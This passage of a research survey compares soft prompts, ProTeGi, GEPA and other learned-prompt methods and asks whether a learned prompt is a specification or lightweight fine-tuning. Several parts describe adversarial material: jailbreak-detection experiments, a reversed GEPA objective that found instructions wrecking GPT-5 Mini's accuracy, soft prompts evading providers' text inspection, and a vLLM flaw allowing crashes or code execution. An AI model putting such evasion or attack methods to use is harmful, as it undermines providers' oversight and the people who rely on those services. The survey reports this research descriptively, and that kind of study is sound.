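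Soft prompts sometimes outperform LoRA. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) describes training two small Llama models, with about 1 and 3 billion weights, to imitate a safer system. The researchers compared 100 soft prompt vectors with a LoRA of the same number of parameters at seven learning rates. Soft prompts produced the larger safety gain at every rate, in some cases by more than 20 percent. However, matching the parameter counts meant using a very small LoRA; the one used by Belanec and colleagues had about 36 times as many parameters as their soft prompt. The result still suggests that soft prompts can compete when storage is limited and someone tunes the learning rate.

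Researchers also still choose soft prompts when they want to keep the model unchanged. *SPADE* (2026) presents a detector of AI-generated text that uses two soft prompts, one trained on AI-written text and the other on human writing. For a new text x, the detector compares log Pr(x | AI prompt) with log Pr(x | human prompt) and picks the prompt with the higher value.

### ProTeGi

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced ProTeGi, which optimizes a prompt without leaving ordinary language. It needs a starting prompt, labelled examples and a language model that accepts and returns text. Each round has five steps:

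1. Run the current prompt on 64 training examples and collect the mistakes.
2. Show a language model the prompt and four of the mistakes, and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have caused them. Pryzant and colleagues call these reasons gradients, because they indicate what to change.
3. For each reason, ask the model to rewrite the prompt to fix the problem.
4. Ask for two paraphrases of each new prompt.
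5. Test a random selection of these candidates on labelled examples and keep the best four for the next round.

Testing every candidate on all the data would be expensive, so the last step spends more tests on promising candidates. It repeatedly picks the candidate with the highest value of

Q + c√(log t / N)

where Q is the candidate's average score so far, N the number of examples already used to test it, t the number of the current step, and c a constant. The second term is large for candidates with few tests, which gives them a chance to prove themselves. With an average of 25 tests per candidate, this rule gave an F1 of 0.83 on one task, compared with 0.77 when every candidate got the same number of tests.

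ProTeGi was tested on detecting jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules), hate speech, false political statements and sarcasm in Arabic tweets. Machine learning engineers wrote each starting prompt in one quick pass. After six rounds with GPT-3.5, ProTeGi had improved on these prompts by an average of 15.3 percent, and it scored 3.9 percent higher than a search that only paraphrased prompts. The gain over the starting prompts may be somewhat inflated, because the reported score is the best among the final candidates on just 150 test examples. Test scores peaked after about three rounds, and a run could take more than an hour.

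The method depends on models that follow instructions well. On jailbreak detection, it reached an F1 of 0.55 with the original GPT-3, 0.85 with ChatGPT and 0.88 with GPT-4.

Because the prompts are readable, a person can spot when the search has gone wrong. In one example, the model missed a jailbreak in which a user asked about child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The prompt was criticized for focusing too narrowly on jailbreaks and rewritten to ask whether a message was related to child grooming, which any reader would see is a different task.

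### GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, applied a similar idea to systems that combine several prompts with tools such as a search engine. GEPA keeps a pool of candidates, each with a full set of prompts for the system:

1. Pick a candidate from the pool and run it on a few training examples.
2. Record the model's reasoning, the output of any tools, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler.
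3. Show this record to a language model and have it diagnose the problem and rewrite one of the prompts.
4. Run the new version on the same examples. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and test it on a separate validation set.
5. When the budget of runs is used up, return the candidate with the best average score on the validation set.

The choice in the first step favors variety. Suppose candidate A solves validation questions 1 and 2, B solves only question 3, and C solves only question 1. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every question. It then picks A with probability two thirds and B with probability one third, in proportion to the number of questions on which each is best. A search that always picked A might never use what helped B with question 3. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always picking the best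 candidate.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes a model's weights. Both started from Qwen3 8B, an open model.

| Task | Starting prompts | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
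| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs of the system per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. Most of GEPA's lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where a written rule can fix a recurring mistake. The starting prompt for HotpotQA's second search only told the model to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version adds that the query should target information that is still missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region. GRPO did better on AIME, where general advice may be less useful.

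GEPA also works on models whose weights are private. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average on the same tasks from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts optimized for Qwen3 8B and used unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini raised its average to 62.0. But a soft prompt trained for one of these models cannot simply be moved to the other.

Even a readable prompt can have effects readers would not expect. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective to find instructions that made GPT-5 Mini fail. One kept the original task and answer format but added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76 to 10 percent, mostly because the model copied the placeholder from the format instruction instead of giving its answer.

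### Whether written criticism works like a gradient

A numerical gradient depends on the correct answers, so training on wrong answers should make a model worse. Melcer and colleagues tested whether this also holds for textual gradients. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to optimize prompts for graduate-level science questions, arithmetic with invented operations, and logic puzzles about who is lying. Each task had 30 training questions.

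Replacing every correct training answer with a wrong one did not significantly reduce accuracy on any task. Removing the answers reduced accuracy only on the logic puzzles. The prompts also did not overfit. Accuracy on the training questions was about the same after ten passes as after one, and prompts trained on wrong answers did not lead the model to reproduce them.

Melcer and colleagues think the optimization mostly adds general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to fit the length limit. Asking the model to improve a prompt, without examples, raised accuracy on the science questions and the arithmetic. Feedback from examples raised accuracy on the arithmetic even more.

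One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles included the false statement that every puzzle has a definite answer, although "unknown" is sometimes correct. The mistake came from a second model, whose criticism of the answers wrongly treated one puzzle as solvable. The false rule raised the score because the model answered "unknown" far too often. AutoPrompt's string that made BERT always answer "bishop" exploited the same kind of imbalance, but anyone who knew the puzzles could find and delete the false sentence in the logic-puzzle prompt.

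These results do not show that correct labels are useless. ProTeGi and GEPA also use labels to choose among candidate prompts, and Melcer and colleagues ran only five trials of each configuration that did so. They estimated that a comparison of this size had a 12 percent chance of detecting even a large effect. In one exploratory comparison, choosing prompts using data with wrong answers lowered accuracy on the arithmetic. On the logic puzzles, testing five new versions per round worked significantly better than accepting each new version untested, but testing only one did not. At least on that task, the method seems to work by proposing varied prompts and keeping the good ones, which is closer to trial and error than to following a gradient.

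### The case for accepting vectors

Yang and colleagues at Salesforce argue that text is a poor way to customize a model for many changing tasks. They want providers to keep weights and gradients private but let customers submit a fixed number of prompt vectors alongside text.

Their main evidence is an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SST-5, a film-review task with five grades of sentiment. They compared a hand-written prompt, a text prompt optimized by TextGrad, and a soft prompt trained by gradient descent, varying only the number of labelled examples. More examples made little difference to the hand-written prompt's performance. The TextGrad prompt improved at first and then leveled off, while the soft prompt kept improving across the whole range.

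This is plausible for SST-5, because the line between "good" and "great" is a convention that many examples can convey better than a short description. But the experiment covers only one model and one task, and TextGrad may not be the best text method. When Agrawal and colleagues tested both TextGrad and GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini, TextGrad averaged 59.1 and GEPA averaged 65.2.

Yang and colleagues also looked at attention in two layers of the model. Tokens in the review attended broadly to the 32 soft prompt vectors but sparsely to the optimized text. They take this as a sign that the vectors control the model more persistently, though attention alone does not show how much a prompt affects the answer.

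Customers without access to gradients would need another way to find good vectors. They could try many vectors and compare the scores, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such methods generally do worse than gradient descent, and therefore describe their soft prompt results as an upper bound on what customers could achieve.

On safety, they argue that accepting vectors would not reveal more of a model's private information, because an attacker would still see only the model's outputs, under the same query limits. They concede that vectors could make searching for particular behaviors more efficient, and they offer no formal proof that the risks are equal. That efficiency matters because an attacker with a limited number of queries might find with vectors what a search over text would miss.

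The argument about leaks also omits that soft prompts are harder to inspect than text prompts. A provider can check a text prompt for a harmful request before running it. It has no equally reliable check for vectors, because the tokens nearest to a soft prompt can describe a harmless task while the prompt makes the model perform a different one. The provider would have to rely more on monitoring the model's output.

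### Which tools accept soft prompts

Open software already accepts vectors as prompts. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains how to send them to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Once the operator turns the feature on, a user can submit a matrix with one row per position, either alone or mixed with text in a chat message. In June 2026, AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* described the same option for vLLM on Amazon's own AI chips. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* documents it for NIM, a package for running models, but only when NIM uses vLLM. NVIDIA says its Dynamo software also accepts vectors.

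These companies mostly promote the feature for other purposes. AWS suggests it for input from image encoders or retrieval systems, and NVIDIA for keeping prompt text off the server. The feature also works for soft prompts, but users must train them elsewhere, for example with Hugging Face's PEFT library. The choice of training software can matter, since Kongsomjit and colleagues got worse results when they swapped the PEFT library and their own training code between two experiments.

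Accepting vectors has also created security problems in the software that loads them. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* describes a flaw in how some versions of vLLM loaded submitted vectors, which could let an attacker crash the server and possibly run code on it. According to the security company Rapid7, later versions added a protection against this flaw, but simultaneous requests could get past it until vLLM 0.26.0 fixed the problem. vLLM's documentation still warns that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server. It advises operators to enable the feature only for trusted users, and a public service cannot assume that its customers are trustworthy.

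## Whether a learned prompt is a specification or lightweight fine-tuning

A learned prompt goes where a person would write an instruction, but an optimizer finds it from labelled examples, as in fine-tuning. Researchers disagree about whether such a prompt specifies the task or is just a small set of trained parameters.

A specification states the wanted task in a way that a person could check against what was intended. "Decide whether this review is favorable" is a specification, because readers can tell whether it is the task they had in mind. Lester and colleagues set a higher standard for an ideally interpretable prompt, which would describe the task clearly in natural language, ask explicitly for a result or action, and make it easy to see why the model responds as it does. Lightweight fine-tuning adapts a model by training a small number of parameters on labelled examples.

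The two notions are not opposites. One is about what a person can do with a prompt and the other is about how the prompt came to be, so a prompt can be both or neither. Five questions help to classify a given case:

- Did a person who knew the task fix the content, or did a procedure that saw only examples and scores?
- Can a person check the content against the intention?
- Do the model's weights change?
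- How much can the prompt absorb from the training data?
- Does it work on another model?

By definition, a learned prompt is a specification if it can be checked, and it is fine-tuning if its parameters were trained on labelled examples. The other questions provide indirect evidence.

### What the inventors called their methods

Shin and colleagues called AutoPrompt's strings a "parameter-free" alternative to probes because they add no weights to the model. But the search needs labelled data, which they list as a limitation. They also banned common answers from the strings to prevent what they called "cheating", which makes sense only if ordinary tokens can store information from the dataset. Lester and colleagues counted every token in a text prompt as a parameter when they compared the sizes of different methods.

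Li and Liang present prefix tuning as an alternative to fine-tuning, yet they compare it with "other lightweight fine-tuning approaches", which implies that prefix tuning is one of them. Prompting inspired the method, and they describe training input vectors as optimizing an instruction in the form of embeddings. But they stress that a prefix consists of free parameters that do not correspond to real tokens.

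Lester and colleagues contrast prompt tuning with adapters, which rewrite activations inside the network and so change the function that processes the input. Prompt tuning leaves this function fixed and adds to the input. Lester and colleagues write that the prompt captures the "task definition", while the frozen weights hold a general understanding of language.

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) found it unclear whether soft prompts serve as instructions or are "simply more efficient model parameters".

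### The argument for fine-tuning

The argument that a soft prompt is fine-tuning and not a specification has three premises:

1. Gradient descent on labelled examples sets the prompt's content.
2. Nothing in this process ties the vectors to the meanings of words.
3. The vectors can store facts about the dataset that the model did not already have.

The premise about gradient descent is true by definition, and it is enough to classify prompt tuning and prefix tuning as lightweight fine-tuning. The other two premises concern whether the learned prompt could also be a specification.

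There is good evidence that the vectors don't carry word meaning. Khashabi and colleagues' waywardness experiments showed that a soft prompt can lie close to a text about an unrelated task. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* reports a similar problem after ordinary training. OptiPrompt's vectors for BERT scored 48.26 percent on LAMA. When the vectors were initialized randomly, several relations shared the same nearest tokens, and those tokens scored 1.21 percent when used as prompts. Vectors initialized from real words always had those same words as their nearest tokens. Still, trained translators have recovered some task labels from soft prompts, so a faithful description may exist.

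Experiments with random-weight models and random strings showed that soft prompts can also store data. But a prompt that can store facts about its dataset may still work mainly by directing abilities the model already has. This capacity is a reason to be cautious about what a soft prompt contains, but it doesn't show what any particular prompt contains.

The argument is weaker for AutoPrompt's strings, which gradients only help to choose and which have room for very little data.

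### The argument for specification

The argument for calling a soft prompt a specification is that the model processes it with the same weights it uses for any text, so the prompt can only draw on what those weights can already compute. Lester and colleagues argue that this makes a dataset's quirks harder to memorize, which may explain why soft prompts score better on some unfamiliar kinds of text. But adapters had a similar advantage, so it does not set soft prompts apart from other small sets of trained parameters.

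Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) provide more direct support in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*. They trained soft prompts for 17 tasks of six types and tested each one, unchanged, on the other tasks with the same model. A prompt generally worked well on tasks of the same type, and sometimes even beat a prompt trained on the new task, especially if it had been trained on more data. On other types of task, it usually did about as well as random vectors. A prompt that had only memorized one dataset would not transfer this way, so these prompts must contain something more general, such as how to judge sentiment.

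Su and colleagues also recorded which units in the model's feed-forward layers each prompt activated. With RoBERTa-large, prompts trained for the same task from different random starts had an average overlap score of 39.4 percent, compared with 21.4 percent for prompts trained for different tasks. This overlap predicted transfer between tasks better than vector similarity did, though neither predicted it very well. Two prompts can therefore have similar effects even if their vectors are not close together.

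The argument shows that a soft prompt can function as an instruction in the model's computation, but not that a person can check the prompt against what was intended. A fully fine-tuned sentiment classifier also contains general information about sentiment, but a person can't read its weights as a statement and compare them with the intention.

### Whether inputs and weights differ only in bookkeeping

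One objection is that calling a soft prompt an input is an accounting choice. If f is the model, θ its weights, P the soft prompt and x the input, one can define a second model

g(x; θ, P) = f([P; x]; θ)

and count P among the weights of g. Prompt tuning is then fine-tuning of g with most of the weights frozen.

Lester and colleagues say that a soft prompt can be thought of as a fixed series of special tokens whose embeddings are the only thing training can change. Suppose an engineer adds 100 tokens to T5's vocabulary, puts them before every input, and trains only their 100 rows in the embedding table. The engineer has fine-tuned the model, because the embedding table is part of its weights, yet every calculation is the same as in prompt tuning.

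The objection refutes the argument that a soft prompt can't be fine-tuning because the weights stay fixed, but it doesn't show that a prompt is equivalent to any other set of trained parameters. A prefix cannot change the relative attention that a single layer gives to the input's tokens, wherever it is stored, but LoRA can. Relabelling the prompt also doesn't change how readable it is. If the 100 new rows were copies of the embeddings for a written instruction, anyone could look up the matching words, but trained rows usually have no matching words.

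Removing a learned prompt restores the original model, but the same is true of a LoRA whose matrices are stored separately, so reversibility doesn't make a learned prompt an instruction.

### Moving prompts between models

The meaning of an English instruction does not depend on any one model, so the instruction should have some effect on every model that has learned English. Trained parameters normally work only in the network they were trained with. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* tested where AutoPrompt's strings fall between these two extremes, using 15 models and the facts in LAMA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models and the average for all 15. For the prompts in the last column, BERT proposed candidate tokens and T5-Large chose among them.

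| Model tested | Hand-written prompts | Strings found with BERT | Strings found with BERT and T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.8 | 50.1 | 41.1 |
| BERT-large | 35.8 | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.6 | 37.8 | 38.6 |
| T5-Large | 28.2 | 32.3 | 44.5 |
| GPT-2, smallest | 7.2 | 4.7 | 10.2 |
| Average of 15 models | 22.0 | 26.9 | 29.5 |

The unreadable strings found with BERT lost much of their accuracy on other types of model, but they still beat the hand-written prompts on average. On the 14 models not used in the search, they averaged 25.2 percent, compared with 21.1 percent for the hand-written prompts. However, always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 26.9 percent, so part of what transferred may have been a tendency to give common answers.

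Searching with two models did not always help. When T5-Large proposed the tokens and GPT-2 Medium chose among them, the average was 16.0 percent, compared with 18.9 percent for strings found with T5-Large alone.

Soft prompts hardly transferred between models. A model can accept another model's vectors only if its embeddings have the same length, so the researchers tested transfer among seven models whose embeddings all have 768 numbers. Transferred prompts scored below 5 percent, except between a model and a smaller version trained to imitate it. Those pairs probably did better because the smaller model's embeddings started as copies of the larger one's.

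Su and colleagues built a small network, called a projector, to convert soft prompts for RoBERTa-large into soft prompts for T5-XXL. They trained it on one task and used it on prompts for others. After training on laptop reviews, the projector produced a prompt that scored 89.3 percent on the film reviews in SST-2, compared with 97.4 percent for a prompt trained directly on T5-XXL. Its prompt for the inference task MNLI scored 32.4 percent, about the same as random vectors. A projector trained on MNLI worked on other inference tasks but not on sentiment.

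This is weaker evidence of portability than it seems. The projector learned from labelled laptop reviews, so it might produce a general sentiment prompt for T5-XXL whatever prompt it receives. That would explain its success on film reviews and its failure on inference tasks.

Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, compared trained embeddings with those of ordinary words. They used three models that combine text and images, one that generates pictures, one that finds objects and one that classifies images. For each of 40 visual concepts, such as a particular kind of dog, they trained the embedding of one new word on eight images. They then moved it to another model using a linear map fitted on more than 40,000 words that both models shared.

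Embeddings of ordinary words held out when the map was fitted worked nearly as well in the second model as its own embeddings. Trained embeddings lost much of their performance when mapped, particularly if training had kept them close to an existing word. The map evidently preserved the meanings ordinary words have in these models, so a poor map cannot easily explain the loss. The trained embeddings must have relied on details of the model they were trained on, and Trabucco and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks. The experiment involved image concepts and single vectors, but its results agree with those for language tasks.

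### Whether models follow written prompts

Hand-written prompts have so far served as clear cases of specification. A person can check what they say, but the model may not follow them. Webson and Pavlick tested this with the inference task RTE, using more than 30 templates written in advance. Some asked the right question, such as "Are we justified in saying that…?" Misleading ones asked about something else, such as whether the passage was about sports. Irrelevant ones put an unrelated sentence, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes, between the passage and the statement.

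The models learned from up to 256 examples, in most cases by updating their weights. They learned just as fast with irrelevant templates as with correct instructions. GPT-3, which saw 16 examples in its prompt, showed the same pattern. Misleading templates slowed some models but not others. Models generally did much worse with templates that added no text.

The choice of answer words mattered more than the instruction. With 32 examples, one model's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the passage implied the statement than when "no" meant that. Another model, T0, learned faster from a misleading question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a correct question answered with "cat" or "dog".

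The examples in these tests could have made the instructions unnecessary, so the results without examples are more informative. T0 was an early model trained to follow instructions. Its most broadly trained version, T0++, responded differently to the different kinds of template, but it scored 78 percent on RTE when the template asked whether the statement was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the correct instructions. Since all the statements were grammatical, a model that answered that question would have said yes every time and scored 52.7 percent.

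Webson and Pavlick doubted that models understood prompts as people do, but they had not tested people. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested people on similar items in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* People also ignored irrelevant sentences and judged whether a passage implied a statement. When the template was a remark about Middle English inflections, people were right 79 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for T0++ and 75 percent for GPT-4. A model's success with an irrelevant prompt is therefore not a sign that it fails to understand instructions.

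When given misleading prompts, people answered the question they were asked, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to keep judging whether one sentence implied the other. GPT-4 behaved more like people, though its results varied a lot between prompts.

More recent models follow such instructions much better if they are large enough. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave Qwen3.5 models instructions that conflict with the usual task, such as choosing a wrong answer, reporting the opposite sentiment or doubling the result of a calculation. Their failure rate is

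Pr(usual answer despite the conflicting instruction | correct answer with the normal instruction)

so it covers only questions the model could answer. On a reading test for middle-school students, the rate fell from 95.7 percent for the model with 0.8 billion weights to 4.2 percent for the one with 27 billion. On two sets of science questions, it fell from 79.8 to 0.5 percent and from 70.6 to 1.4 percent. There was an exception on one arithmetic dataset, where the largest model ignored the instruction more often than the one with 9 billion weights.

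Some weaknesses persist in instruction-trained models. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports that accuracy drops when the style of the answer labels changes, though the style is irrelevant to the question. It attributes this bias to the models' original training. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests models on eight kinds of request that conflict with habits from later training, including requests for deliberately incorrect answers, which are rare in the training data.

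The Qwen results come from one family of models, but they suggest that written instructions now control large models more than they did in 2021. This strengthens the contrast with soft prompts, because the text a person checks is more likely to determine the model's behavior.

### Hard cases

| Case | What fixed the content | Can a person check it? | Room for training data | Use on another model |
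|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt string | Search guided by gradients | Rarely | Small | Works, usually less well |
| Soft prompt started from an instruction | A person, then gradient descent | Only the starting text | Large | Usually fails |
| Searched few-shot examples | People wrote them, a search chose them | Yes, one by one | Large, in plain sight | Can be tried unchanged |
| Readable instruction chosen by score | A search | Yes | Small to moderate | Can be tried unchanged |

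The model's weights stay fixed in every case, so the question about weights does not help here.

An AutoPrompt string is not necessarily a specification, even though anyone can type it. One string for a person's religion, found with BERT and T5-Large, was "dynasty mosques helped peacefully spread". A reader can guess the topic, and "mosques" suggests that the prompt may favor Islam as an answer, but the words do not state the task. The string is not fine-tuning in the usual sense either, because the search selects existing tokens without training any numbers. It is a very small case of fine-tuning if each token counts as a parameter, as in Lester and colleagues' comparison.

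A soft prompt that starts as a written instruction may stop meaning what the instruction says, even if training moves its vectors only slightly. Trabucco and colleagues limited how far each trained embedding could move from its starting word. Half the distance to the nearest other word was enough for full performance, even though the starting word was still the closest. An embedding closest to "cat" could make an image generator draw a vase. Starting from a relevant word gave no clear advantage over starting from an unrelated one. The written instruction is still a specification, but the small change to its vectors is fine-tuning, and someone has to test what that change does.

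When a learned prompt consists of few-shot examples chosen by search, a person can read every example and check its answer. But the examples specify the task only partly, because many different rules can fit them. At about 15 bits per token, a 2,000-token prompt can carry 30,000 bits, far more than an AutoPrompt string. It is also uncertain what the model takes from the examples. Webson and Pavlick cite work by Min and colleagues in which models did just as well when the examples had wrong labels. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show what the inputs look like and which answers are possible.

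LPAQA and GEPA both produce readable prompts chosen only by their score. Such a prompt can be a specification, because a person can check what it says even though a search produced it. But it may specify the wrong task. For example, a reader can see that LPAQA's high-scoring prompt "x who converted to y" leaves out people who were born into their religion. Prompts from a search need more careful checking than those a person wrote, because the search keeps whatever raises the score, even if nobody meant it.

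### Why the question may have no single answer

In their conclusion, Lester and colleagues call soft prompts "task-defining parameters", which describes them as both trained parameters and a specification of the task. The two descriptions are compatible if "defining" means only that the parameters determine which task the model performs. A person may still be unable to tell what the task is by examining the parameters.

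One could also reject the choice between specification and fine-tuning, since the two notions are useful for different questions and learned prompts vary widely. An operator who serves many tasks from one model has good reason to treat soft prompts as inputs, because requests with different soft prompts can share a batch. A researcher who uses a soft prompt to measure what a model knows has to treat it as trained parameters, because the prompt may have supplied some of the answers.

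Under these definitions, though, soft prompts and prefixes as people normally train them are fairly clearly lightweight fine-tuning and not specifications, because nobody can yet reliably check whether they match what someone intended.
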